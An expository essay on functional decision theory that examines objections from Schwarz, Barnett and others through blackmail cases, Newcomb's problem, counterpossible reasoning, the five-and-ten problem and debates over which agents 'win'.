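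A blackmailer can profit even if her predictions are too inaccurate for refusal to work. She loses $1,000,000 herself whenever a victim refuses, so she should start the program only if she is at least 99.9% sure of payment. But if nearly everybody pays, she can reach that level of confidence with a crude method. Suppose that 9,900 people in 10,000 would pay and that she wrongly threatens 5% of those who would refuse. She collects $9.9 million from the payers and loses $5 million on the five refusers she threatens, which leaves her with $4.9 million. Each refuser's expected loss is $50,000, compared with $1,000 for paying, so an FDT agent who knew these figures would pay.

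### Threats that come regardless

If the blackmailer instead makes no prediction and starts the program against everyone, refusing no longer prevents the blackmail. Refusing always costs $1,000,000 and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent pays, as CDT and EDT agents do.

Often the victim won't know which kind of blackmailer she faces. Let r be the probability that the blackmailer threatens everyone, and suppose that otherwise the blackmailer predicts perfectly and threatens only those who would pay. A policy of refusing then costs r × $1,000,000 on average, so it is better than paying only if r is below 0.1%.

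In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent takes one box if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the forecast depends on her decision function, because she risks $1,000 for a chance of gaining $1,000,000. If she refuses blackmail, she risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000, so she needs to be almost certain of the dependence.

### Is it too late to avoid the threat?

Schwarz thinks refusing is insane even if the blackmailer is a very good predictor. In his example, someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public, and he can keep it quiet by paying $1 once. FDT recommends refusing because a person who refuses would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz finds this irrelevant because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for someone who has already received the threat.

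He adds two stipulations. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but can err, so an FDT agent might really find himself in this position. The victim is also certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage later blackmailers. (The small demand makes the example more demanding than it looks. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if the false-positive rate is below one in a million.)

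Yudkowsky and Soares would answer, as they do about the visible million, that the agent might have observed something different if her action were different.

A reader of Schwarz's blog quoted another reply from the forum LessWrong. According to this reply, the blackmailer had to consider how the victim would respond before deciding whether to send the letter. The victim's deliberation may therefore be happening only in the hypothetical case the blackmailer considered, and her decision settles whether it is. If she refuses, it was very probably only hypothetical. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. He thinks he understands the idea behind the reply, but he finds no argument in it for why this should matter to a rational choice.

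The reply would be stronger if the blackmailer ran a conscious simulation of the victim, who then couldn't tell whether she was the simulation. But a blackmailer might instead know the victim's character well. The victim then has no doubt that she is real, and the reply amounts to the claim that people who would refuse get fewer letters. Schwarz accepts that claim but denies that someone who has a letter should give any weight to the possibility that it never came.

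This is the same disagreement as the one about the visible million, but an FDT agent fares worse here. She loses $1,000,000 by refusing, and she knows she is one of the rare people for whom the policy failed. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

### Pride as an alternative

Schwarz agrees that being the kind of person who refuses can be an advantage, but he thinks an agent can get this advantage through a change in what she cares about instead of a change in her decision theory. Suppose the victim is so proud that she would rather both she and the blackmailer suffer than give in. Refusing then has the consequences she prefers, so she refuses even if she follows CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves her alone.

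Similarly, CDT recommends cooperating with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma if each prisoner minds the other's sentence as much as her own. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have favoured preferences like these, since situations resembling blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma were probably common among our ancestors. An agent with these preferences would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks problems like Newcomb's practically never arise in a world like ours.

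In mechanical blackmail, the victim's pride makes her refuse only if it is worth more than $999,000 to her, the difference between the damage and the demand. A victim with this much pride refuses whether the false-positive rate is 0.09% or 50%, and she also refuses a blackmailer who threatens everyone. An FDT agent without pride would pay when the rate is 50% or when the blackmailer threatens everyone. The victim could instead feel pride only towards blackmailers who would have left a refuser alone, but she would then need to know what the blackmailer's choice depended on, just as an FDT agent does.

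Pride explains how a CDT agent could come to refuse, and why people might admire her for it, but it also leaves open the original question of what a victim who cares only about the money should do with the letter. Schwarz still says she should pay.

### When carrying out a threat is rational

So far, the blackmailer has followed a fixed rule while the victim chose a policy. But the blackmailer can choose a policy too. This idea predates the debate about FDT. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces it to Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that an irreversible commitment to a conditional choice can serve as a threat.

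Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) asks which commitments a rational person would keep. He imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The one with the earlier crop wants help with his harvest and offers to help with the other's in return. Once he has been helped, keeping his promise would only take up his time, and he is about to move to Florida, so his reputation doesn't matter. Gauthier thinks he should keep it anyway, because he is still better off than if he had made no promise and harvested alone.

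A failed threat is different. Suppose two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane, and one decides to stop contributing. The other threatens to let the lane decay if he does, although she would rather maintain it alone than lose it. If he stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves her worse off than if she had never made it, so on Gauthier's account she shouldn't carry it out. If she knows this in advance, she can't sincerely make the threat.

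Gauthier had earlier defended deterrence by arguing that a threat worth making is worth carrying out. He changed his mind because the failure of a threat is new information showing that the plan did not work. His earlier view resembles an updateless theory, while his later view lets the agent take the failure into account.

He makes an exception for policies. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutters may lose money on one retaliation and still profit from the policy overall. But the exception doesn't cover what he calls apocalyptic threats, because carrying one out would do the threatener more harm than the whole policy could do good.

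None of this applies to the mechanical blackmailer. Gauthier's argument is about people who must decide whether to carry out a threat after it has failed. The blackmailer leaves that decision to the program, so she only has to decide whether to start it.

Gauthier's test also applies to the victim, where it gives a different answer from FDT. Suppose she has a policy of refusing, meets one blackmailer in her life, and receives a letter by mistake. Refusing costs her $1,000,000, whereas without the policy she would have lost $1,000, so by Gauthier's test she should pay. Refusing would pass the test only if the policy had already saved her from at least 999 other demands of $1,000, or she expected it to. An FDT agent refuses however many blackmailers she meets, because with a false-positive rate of 0.09%, the policy saves her an average of $100 per blackmailer.

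Gauthier says that a policy of resisting threats may be the rational response to someone who would make them. He adds that threats might be altogether irrational in a world of fully rational people, but he doesn't pursue the point.

### Whose policy responds to whose

Suppose that the blackmailer predicts perfectly and chooses between two rules. She can threaten only people who would pay, or she can threaten everyone. Each cell gives her result and then the victim's:

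| | Victim's policy is to pay | Victim's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten only payers | +$1,000, −$1,000 | $0, $0 |
| Threaten everyone | +$1,000, −$1,000 | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 |

If the victim has settled on refusing and the blackmailer adapts to that, the blackmailer threatens only people who would pay, so the victim loses nothing. If the blackmailer has settled on threatening everyone and the victim adapts to that, the victim pays. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, but each person prefers the one in which the other adapts.

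*The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how this can lead to a race to commit first. He compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The first to throw out her steering wheel wins, provided the other driver sees it. A victim can likewise protect herself by committing to refuse before the blackmailer commits to threaten.

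According to Kokotajlo, "before" here refers to what each agent has learned about the other when she makes her choice, not to clock time. A victim who first works out what a blackmailer would do and then adapts her policy to it is responding, even if she decides years before the blackmailer is born. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit early, while they still know little about each other.

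If both do so, they may end up in the bottom right cell, where each loses $1,000,000. Kokotajlo's own example involves two AI systems. Each resolves early on to punish anyone who bullies it, but they have different ideas of what counts as an unfair demand. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

With more than two players, threats can also meet counter-threats. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes a three-player game in which one player successfully threatens another. The threat works only because the third player, who could have threatened back, commits last.

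Letting the players read each other's source code doesn't necessarily help. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. If both players use it, they both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program. But as *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) points out, research on such programs has concentrated on the equilibria and neglected what happens when players fail to coordinate on one. The blackmailer and her victim have that problem, because they prefer different equilibria.

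The victim could reduce her loss in a clash by refusing at random one time in a thousand, so that nobody can predict when she will refuse. A blackmailer who threatens her then collects $1,000 with probability 0.999 and loses $1,000,000 with probability 0.001, for an average loss of $1. A blackmailer who responds to the victim's policy and cares about money will therefore leave her alone. One who threatens everyone will cost her $1,999 on average, compared with $1,000,000 if she always refused. This policy is better for the victim than always paying if fewer than about half of blackmailers would threaten her regardless.

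### Which way the arrow points

The victim needs a graph that shows whether the blackmailer's rule depends on her decision function in order to use FDT's formula. Yudkowsky and Soares draw an arrow from the victim's function to the blackmailer's decision, and on that graph she refuses to pay. If she leaves the arrow out because the blackmailer threatens everyone, she pays.

But the blackmailer may ignore predictions and threaten everyone because she worked out that FDT agents pay when a threat doesn't depend on them. Her rule then depends on the victim's decision function. If that function's output were to refuse even blackmailers who ignore predictions, she would have had no reason to become one. The victim should therefore refuse her but pay a blackmailer who threatens everyone out of habit or stupidity, even though the two could send identical letters.

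The blackmailer can reason in the same way about the victim. If the victim refuses only because she expects blackmailers to give up, then her policy depends on theirs, and a blackmailer who never gives up might change it. Each models the other and would act differently if the other's function had a different output, so by the definition of subjunctive dependence, each one's behaviour depends on the other's function. Drawing both dependences as arrows in a graph would create a loop, and FDT's formula doesn't specify how to intervene on a graph with a loop.

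One could remove the loop by deciding whether the blackmailer or the victim settles her policy first, in Kokotajlo's sense, but the definition of subjunctive dependence doesn't determine which one does. Two victims with the same decision theory, stakes and letter could therefore disagree about whether to pay, because one thinks the blackmailer was responding to her and the other thinks she is responding to the blackmailer.

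## Supposing an output that the function does not give

Even on a graph without loops, FDT requires the agent to suppose something impossible. If her decision function outputs one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. To evaluate two-boxing, she has to set the output to a value that it has in no possible world. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason with counterpossibles, and they consider this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

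They also make a similar accusation against CDT, saying that a causal theorist imagines a different act while the agent's decision function keeps its output, although the function controls the act. Schwarz replies that causal theorists don't have to imagine this. When he asks what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function also outputs one-boxing. He can't mean that the same mathematical function gives a different answer, so he is presumably imagining that she decides in some other way.

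### Running a different function

Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether FDT could do the same, by having the agent ask "what if I used a different decision function?" There are possible worlds in which she does. Call her actual function d. She goes through a list of other functions, works out what she would get by running each one, and copies the best. (The list leaves out d, because d is the function that does the searching.)

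In Newcomb's problem, the predictor modelled the agent's decision function, d. If the agent supposes that she runs some other function f, but leaves the predictor's model of d unchanged, the forecast stays the same whichever f she picks. She therefore takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. To reach FDT's answer, she would have to suppose that everyone who modelled d made predictions as if d behaved like f. That amounts to supposing that d gives an output it doesn't give, which is the impossibility she was trying to avoid.

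### What follows from a falsehood

Schwarz has several worries about impossible suppositions. The first comes from proofs by contradiction, where mathematicians do seem to use them. Suppose there were a largest prime. Multiply all the primes together and add 1, and the result would be a prime larger than all of them. In a proof like this, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the supposition, even a contradiction. If the agent reasons about her decision function in the same way, she gets into trouble:

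1. Her function outputs one-boxing, so "the function outputs two-boxing" is mathematically false.
2. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood.
3. Whatever follows from a supposition would be the case if the supposition were true.
4. So if the function had output two-boxing, box B would have been empty. It would also have held a million dollars, and a round square.

Barnett turns this into an argument that FDT contradicts itself. Suppose an agent has two options, a and b, and a has the better outcome, so FDT should recommend a. To evaluate b, she supposes that her function outputs b. This supposition is false, so it follows that b leads to an outcome even better than a's. FDT should therefore recommend b.

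This argument relies on Barnett's reconstruction of subjunctive dependence, in which everything that follows logically from an output depends on that output. He notes that a defender could choose a different notion of logical consequence. But FDT's formula already avoids premise 3, because the agent sets one variable and updates only the variables that her graph places downstream, without deriving anything from the false output. No sensible graph of Newcomb's problem would place the existence of a round square downstream of that variable.

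The argument does count against anyone who hopes to derive the graph from logic. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a general operator to a graph. Such an operator might, for example, give the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would hold if the twin prime conjecture were false. (The conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.) The operator would need some way to stop everything from following from any false supposition.

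### Incoherent probabilities and Joyce's theorem

Schwarz's second worry is about the agent's probabilities. The agent is certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which entail that her function outputs one-boxing. If she supposes that it outputs two-boxing and stays certain of the axioms, she breaks the rules of probability by giving zero probability to something the axioms entail. If she gives up the axioms instead, she may no longer be sure whether 0 equals 1.

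This matters for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's 1999 representation theorem covers FDT. A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be treated as maximising expected utility, and it supports a decision theory without appealing to intuitions about particular cases. Their reason is that Joyce's theorem leaves open how agents construct their hypotheticals, which they think is the only point on which FDT differs from CDT.

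According to Schwarz, FDT violates two conditions at the start of the theorem. Supposing an act must leave the agent with coherent probabilities, and it must make her certain that she performs the act. But when an FDT agent evaluates refusing blackmail, the letter probably never arrives in her hypothetical, so she doesn't refuse anything.

The second conflict looks avoidable. If the theorem's "acts" were outputs of the function, then supposing an output would make that output certain. The first conflict is more serious. On the small graph for Newcomb's problem, setting the output gives ordinary probabilities for the act, the forecast and the contents of the box. But FDT's probabilities are also meant to cover mathematical facts. If the graph includes the axioms, the agent can cut the arrows from them to her function's output. Her probabilities will still add up to 1, but she will be certain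 of both the axioms and an output that they rule out.

FDT could be tenable without the theorem. Schwarz regards a representation theorem as optional, and says he wouldn't have emphasized its absence if Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't claimed to have one. Still, until someone proves a version that allows impossible suppositions, FDT lacks a kind of support that its rivals have.

### Which other outputs change

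It is also unclear what else would be different if the function gave another output. We know roughly how to suppose that one event had gone differently at one time, but "FDT outputs two-boxing in this problem" is a general statement about every agent who ever runs the function on that input. Schwarz asks whether the function's other outputs would change too. If FDT in fact outputs B in one problem and B′ in another, and the agent supposes that FDT outputs A in the first, does FDT still output B′ in the second? If it doesn't, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

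A commenter on Schwarz's essay gave the example of an aircraft whose controls follow the majority of three identical autopilots. Each autopilot issues commands many times a second in nearly identical circumstances. If supposing a different command now means also supposing one at every similar moment in the past, the plane would already be somewhere other than where its instruments show. The commenter thought that a plane flown by FDT would crash. Schwarz didn't see why it would have to, since one can ask what would have happened if past commands had been different. But he thought it crazy to choose a command by considering only a situation that one is sure isn't real.

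A defender of FDT can answer that the instrument readings change from moment to moment, so each command is the output for a different input and the earlier commands can stay as they were. But the same reasoning applies to the agent and many of her twins. If her room has a red door and her twin's has a green one, their observations differ, so their choices are also outputs for different inputs. To cooperate, she has to suppose that both outputs change together. She therefore needs a graph that links two inputs when they differ in the colour of a door but not when they differ by a tenth of a second of flight, and FDT has no rule for deciding which differences matter.

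### What mathematicians can do

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty with counterpossibles "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. So people can apparently reason from an impossible supposition without concluding that everything is true.

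The comparison works for an agent who hasn't yet decided. She doesn't know what her function will output, just as nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, so she can explore each possibility. But once mathematicians know that a claim is false, they have little reason to suppose it except in proofs by contradiction. FDT is also meant to apply to an agent who already knows what she will do, and reasoning about open conjectures doesn't show how she could evaluate an option she is certain not to take.

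Mathematicians also usually use "if" in the indicative sense. Someone who comes to suspect that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 should also suspect that her calculator is faulty, since it shows 7336. FDT needs the subjunctive sense, in which a working calculator would have shown 7337 if that had been the sum.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an FDT agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function had a different output. People often notice when others are predicting them, and can think about how their choices affect those predictions. Barnett grants this for the sake of argument, because causation has no agreed philosophical analysis either and nobody treats that as fatal to CDT. I think this is a fair reply to someone who refuses to use FDT in Newcomb's problem until it has a complete theory of counterpossibles. But it doesn't tell a programmer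 how to implement FDT, and a simple attempt to do so fails in a surprising way.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a program that has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It cares only about money, and it knows both its own source code and the rule that it gets whatever it takes. It decides like this:

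- Spend a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can each be $0, $5 or $10.
- If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the $5.
- Otherwise, take the $10.

If the search is long enough, the program always takes $5, even though one would expect the search to fail and the program to take $10. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

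Let S be the statement "if the program takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. The program finds the proof and takes $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take $10. In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. So if S is provable, S is true.
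6. The proof system can carry out steps 1 to 5 itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S.
7. The program finds that proof and takes $5.

Everything the program has proved is true. For the same reason, it is also true that if the program takes $10, it gets $20. More thinking won't correct the choice, because the program's logic contains no error. Its mistake was to use the logician's "if" where it needed a counterfactual. Barnett notes that his argument against FDT is a variant of this problem.

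Replacing proofs with conditional probabilities doesn't solve it. If the program is certain of every logical truth and knows its own source code, it already knows which bill it will take, so it can't condition on taking the other one. (Schwarz points out that many philosophers think one can define such conditional probabilities anyway, but the program would still need a definition that gave sensible values.)

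### Repairing the proof search

The program could instead look for any proof of what each bill pays, starting with the shortest, and take the better bill. It takes $10, because it is very easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But *Embedded Agency* points out that this depends on the world being simple. If the payment rule becomes harder to compute, without changing what it pays, the ordinary proofs get longer while the misleading ones hardly do, so the program may find a misleading proof first.

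A commenter in the forum discussion *question issue with the 5 10 problem* mentions another repair, the "chicken rule", which makes the program take $10 if it proves that it will take $5. This blocks step 2. The program can easily prove that taking $10 pays $10, so if it also proved that taking $10 pays nothing, it would have proved that it won't take $10 and so will take $5. The rule would then make it take $10, and S would be false. A sound proof system can't prove a false statement, so it can't prove S.

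The rule doesn't always make the agent's conditionals reliable. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that the lengths of proofs might identify the right counterfactuals. His idea was roughly that if there is a short proof of B from A, and no similarly short proof of not-B from A, then B would be true if A were. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 1 yields 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they aren't, while any other action yields 5. Suppose the agent takes action 1 only if those axioms prove that it would yield 10.

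A short proof then shows that action 1 pays 0. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then the axioms must prove that action 1 pays 10. They can also prove that the agent takes action 1, by checking its search. Together, these prove that the agent gets 10, and therefore that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, axioms that prove their own consistency are inconsistent, so action 1 pays 0.

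Almost everyone believes that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, so it is natural to say that action 1 would have yielded 10. Yet the agent takes another action and gets 5. The chicken rule doesn't help, because consistent axioms never prove that this agent won't take action 1.

Proof search works much better for programs that are trying to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look possible, but Löb's theorem settles the matter. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By the theorem, there is such a proof, and both cooperate. (FairBot also cooperates with a program that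 cooperates unconditionally. A refined version called PrudentBot defects against that program.)

So the same theorem that costs one program $5 lets two others cooperate. Nobody has to draw an arrow between the FairBots, because each works out from the other's source code how it will respond. But this requires the source code, so it doesn't help an agent whose predictor relies on notes about her character.

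### Uncertainty about one's own output

Proof search gives an agent no information about an output until it finds a proof. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Barnett mentions such reasoning as one proposed solution for FDT, because it lets the agent be uncertain about the output of her own decision function. While she deliberates, each output has some probability, so she can condition on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some functional decision theorists hope for an "evidential" FDT, in which the agent would choose the output with the highest conditional expected utility.

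Conditioning on an output would probably bring back EDT's trouble with correlations. Suppose that decision functions like the agent's are more likely to output "smoke" if some unproved conjecture is false, and that she has a bet that pays $1,000,000 if the conjecture is true. The conjecture is more probable conditional on the output "refrain", so she might give up smoking to improve her chances of winning. She can't tell from these probabilities that a forecast by someone who modelled her depends on her output, while the conjecture is merely correlated with it.

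Uncertainty doesn't ensure sensible hypotheticals in simpler cases either. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent who is only 95% sure of facing the five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%. The survey also considers having the agent occasionally try each act, at moments it can't foresee, and learn from the results. It describes an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can judge her character perfectly or read her source code. If she steals only as a random experiment, the interviewer may not be able to predict it, so she may learn that stealing pays, even though she wouldn't get the job if she stole as a matter of policy.

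Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty. Suppose an agent normally takes both boxes, and the predictor is 99% accurate about her normal choice but can't foresee her random experiments. Box B is then full 1% of the time whichever choice she tries, so one-boxing earns $10,000 on average and two-boxing earns $11,000. A CDT agent who expects to two-box calculates the same values. The agent learns CDT's hypotheticals from exploring because her act in a random experiment doesn't depend on her decision function, just as it wouldn't under an intervention on the act.

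### Learning what depends on a function

An agent given a graph drawn by hand doesn't need to prove what would follow from an output or to have tried that output. But someone has to draw the graph, and MacDermott and colleagues say we can't yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent could find out what the graph should contain. They think this would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

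An experimenter can assign acts or decision rules at random, which is enough for CDT and its updateless version. She can also enter many different sums into two calculators and check that their displays keep matching, which is good evidence that they compute the same function. But she can't make the function give a different output for the same input, so she can never observe what would change if it did. Her evidence supports the claim that the calculators match, but FDT's arrows also represent what would happen if the function gave that different output.

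CDT's graph also has this kind of problem to some extent. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent's act results from activity in many transistors or neurons, so someone has to decide which part of the world counts as "the act". If some options take more computation than others and might make the agent overheat, a graph that treats the act as a single variable may miss this. Even so, one can run experiments on acts once one has decided where they begin.

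MacDermott and colleagues described FDT's problem in 2023, and it still seems to be unsolved. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own beliefs, because these logics satisfy the conditions of Löb's theorem. It proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency. Such a logic might prevent arguments like the one that led the program to take $5, but it is about what an agent can consistently believe, and she would still need to know what depends on her decision function.

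Other recent work does not address the question. The 2025 defence of FDT against MacAskill's bomb case assumes subjunctive dependence, and neither Neal nor Sjölander tries to derive it from evidence.

### Being a different kind of agent

Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in the problem she faces. Such agents are possible, whether or not they follow FDT, so no absurdity follows and her probabilities can stay coherent.

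Barnett makes a similar suggestion by distinguishing two readings of the claim that an agent's decision function could have had a different output. The claim is false if it is about the particular function she actually runs, but it may be true if it is about whichever function she runs, because she could have run another one.

This also exposes a gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument against supposing that the agent runs a different function, f. They assumed that the predictor would still have modelled d, but a predictor who studied her while she ran f would have modelled f. If she supposes that she was already running f when the predictor studied her, she gets the same figures as an FDT agent without supposing anything impossible.

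The substitute causes a problem when the agent faces a distant twin, whose designers independently arrived at the same decision function on the other side of the universe. If the agent had been of a different kind, her twin would not have changed, so she defects, as MacDermott and colleagues' updateless CDT agent does.

Barnett suggests holding fixed that the agent and her twin run the same function, without fixing which function it is. Then if she had been a different kind of agent, her twin would have been different too, so she should cooperate. This makes sense when both programs come from one source file. But the distant twin shares no such file with her, so it is unclear why changing one agent's function should change the other's.

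Schwarz says he doesn't know why Yudkowsky and Soares hold fixed that the agent follows FDT. Distant twins may be part of the reason. Suppose the agent is certain that she and a distant twin both run a particular function. If she then supposes that this function gives a different output, both of them act differently under that supposition, even if they have no common cause. She needs a counterpossible to get this result. With a predictor who has studied her, or a twin built from the same source file, she can get it by supposing that she had been a different kind of agent.

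## Judging the counterfactuals by what agents win

Yudkowsky and Soares can't yet explain how to suppose that a function gives a different output, but their main argument for FDT is that agents who use its hypotheticals end up with more than agents who use the alternatives. One-boxers have long made a similar argument against CDT, usually as a taunt: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

### Riches for the irrational

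Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. People who take one box leave with far more money, on average, than people who take both.
2. Anyone can foresee this before choosing, including a two-boxer.
3. If people who choose one option foreseeably end up richer on average than people who choose another, then someone who wants only money should not choose the other.
4. So someone who wants only money should not take both boxes.

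Two-boxers accept the first two premises and reject the third. David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. He quoted the moral that Gibbard and Harper had drawn in 1978: if a good predictor richly rewards irrationality that she foresees, irrational people will get rich. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, since the money is in place before they act. (Oesterheld and Conitzer designed their box-selling case to block this reply.)

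Lewis then asked whether one-boxers should at least accept the moral, whatever they think rationality is. He imagined a predictor who instead leaves the million only for people she predicts will make the choice EDT calls irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, one-boxers get the million, so EDT recommends one-boxing. If it is two-boxing, EDT recommends two-boxing for the same reason. If EDT ranks the options equally, the predictor never leaves a million, and two-boxing is then $1,000 better, so the options aren't equal. Every case ends in a contradiction. An EDT agent has a reason to make any choice she expects to go with riches, so she can miss out only if the outcome surprises her. Lewis concluded that the two sides had reached a standoff.

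An FDT agent can predictably win less than other agents. When the predictor bases its predictions on genes, one-boxers leave far richer on average than two-boxers, yet FDT recommends two-boxing. A defender of FDT has to answer as Lewis did, that the money was reserved for people with the right gene, and so can't accept the third premise as it stands. Comparing the average winnings of people who chose differently amounts to conditioning on the act, so anyone who accepts the premise has already assumed that EDT is right.

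### Equal opportunities

Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Chloe recalls an earlier game with transparent boxes. She and Erica each saw that the box that might have held $1 million was empty. A third player, Fred, saw that his was full and left the extra $1,000 behind. Erica and Chloe agree that Fred made a mistake, although he ended up richer than either of them.

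Erica follows EDT, so she has to explain why Fred's riches don't count in his favour. She says that he had different evidence and so faced a different choice. A fair comparison, for her, is between people who face the same choice many times. With opaque boxes and a predictor who is 90% accurate, one-boxing then averages $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. (An FDT agent would reject Erica's restriction, because she thinks Fred chose correctly.)

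Chloe replies that the opaque box is full more often in Erica's long run than in hers. She wants to compare the two choices over the same series of boxes. Two-boxing then earns $1,000 more per round whichever series she uses, as in CDT's own calculation.

Erica then reminds her of a game with a black door and a white door. A predictor who is 80% accurate put $100 behind the door she predicted the player would not choose. Someone who always picks black wins $20 on average, but the white door would have paid $80 on average in the same games. The same holds with the colours reversed, so both choices fail Chloe's test. She finally proposes judging rationality by the wealth an agent creates over the long run rather than the wealth she has.

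### Three ways to keep score

Schwarz similarly argues that whether FDT's followers do better than CDT's depends on what one counts. One can count at least three things: what an agent wins in the situation she is already in, what she wins over all the situations that her disposition brings about (as an engineer would when deciding what kind of agent to build), or what everyone who follows the theory wins.

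The ranking depends on the measure. In the table, the transparent boxes hold the usual amounts and the predictor is 99% accurate. The twin case is the prisoner's dilemma between the distant twins, whose designers never met. In the first row, the agent sees a full box, or her twin cooperates. In the second row's twin entry, an engineer builds only one of the two agents, while the other already follows FDT and still believes it faces a copy of itself.

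| What one counts | Transparent boxes: CDT | Transparent boxes: FDT | Distant twin: CDT | Distant twin: FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winnings in the present situation | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Winnings over all situations her disposition brings about | $11,000 | $990,010 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Winnings of everyone who follows the theory | $11,000 | $990,010 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

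Each row matches a way of building hypotheticals. To find out what an agent would have won by following another theory, we have to suppose that she follows it and decide what else changes. In the first row, only her act changes, as in CDT. In the second, her policy and its physical effects change, and in the third, every agent who computes the same function changes. We therefore can't use winnings to choose between these counterfactuals, because we must already have chosen one to work out the winnings.

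Schwarz thinks the best test of a decision theory is how well its agents do across many decision problems, however they came to face them. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents, who are burned by the bomb and lose $1,000,000 to the mechanical blackmailer. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one. He also finds the engineer's question sensible, but says the answer depends on the environment, since the engineer shouldn't build an FDT agent if someone has set out to punish them.

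A commenter on Schwarz's essay proposed treating decision problems like software tests. Each problem is written as a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a decision theory passes if it picks the highest-scoring strategy. The commenter claimed that only FDT passes every test. Schwarz answered that someone still has to decide what counts as passing. Using a whole strategy as the program's input already rules out the first row of the table.

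### Fair problems

*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, an online essay, quotes Yudkowsky's advice to look first at which agents leave with the most money and then work out from them what is reasonable. It objects that people can be rewarded for being irrational. If someone paid you whenever you honestly believed the conclusion of a fallacious argument, you would profit from believing it, but the argument would still be fallacious. In response, a defender of FDT can try to limit which winnings count.

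Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such rewards prove nothing. They give the example of a theory that tells agents to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, which makes its followers rich if a predictor pays exactly the people who follow it. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she responds only to which boxes the agent will take, not to how the agent decides. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They know of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

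A mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts follows EDT is clearly unfair, because two agents who would act alike in every situation can receive different amounts. Yudkowsky and Soares also exclude a mind reader who pays people for being disposed to two-box in Newcomb's problem, because that rewards behaviour in a different problem. The definition of fairness is less clear here, since they don't say how to tell a different problem from another branch of the same one. With transparent boxes, for example, someone who sees an empty box has lost the million because of what she would have done on seeing a full one, and Yudkowsky and Soares count that as the same problem.

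Yudkowsky and Soares raise a harder case. A copy of an FDT agent chooses an act, and any player who then chooses the same act loses. An FDT agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents might win. The outcome depends only on what the player does, so the game meets the definition of fairness, but they still consider it unfair to the FDT agent. They would compare her result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of a CDT agent. They don't know a general way to make such conversions, and they say they have no formal criterion of fairness.

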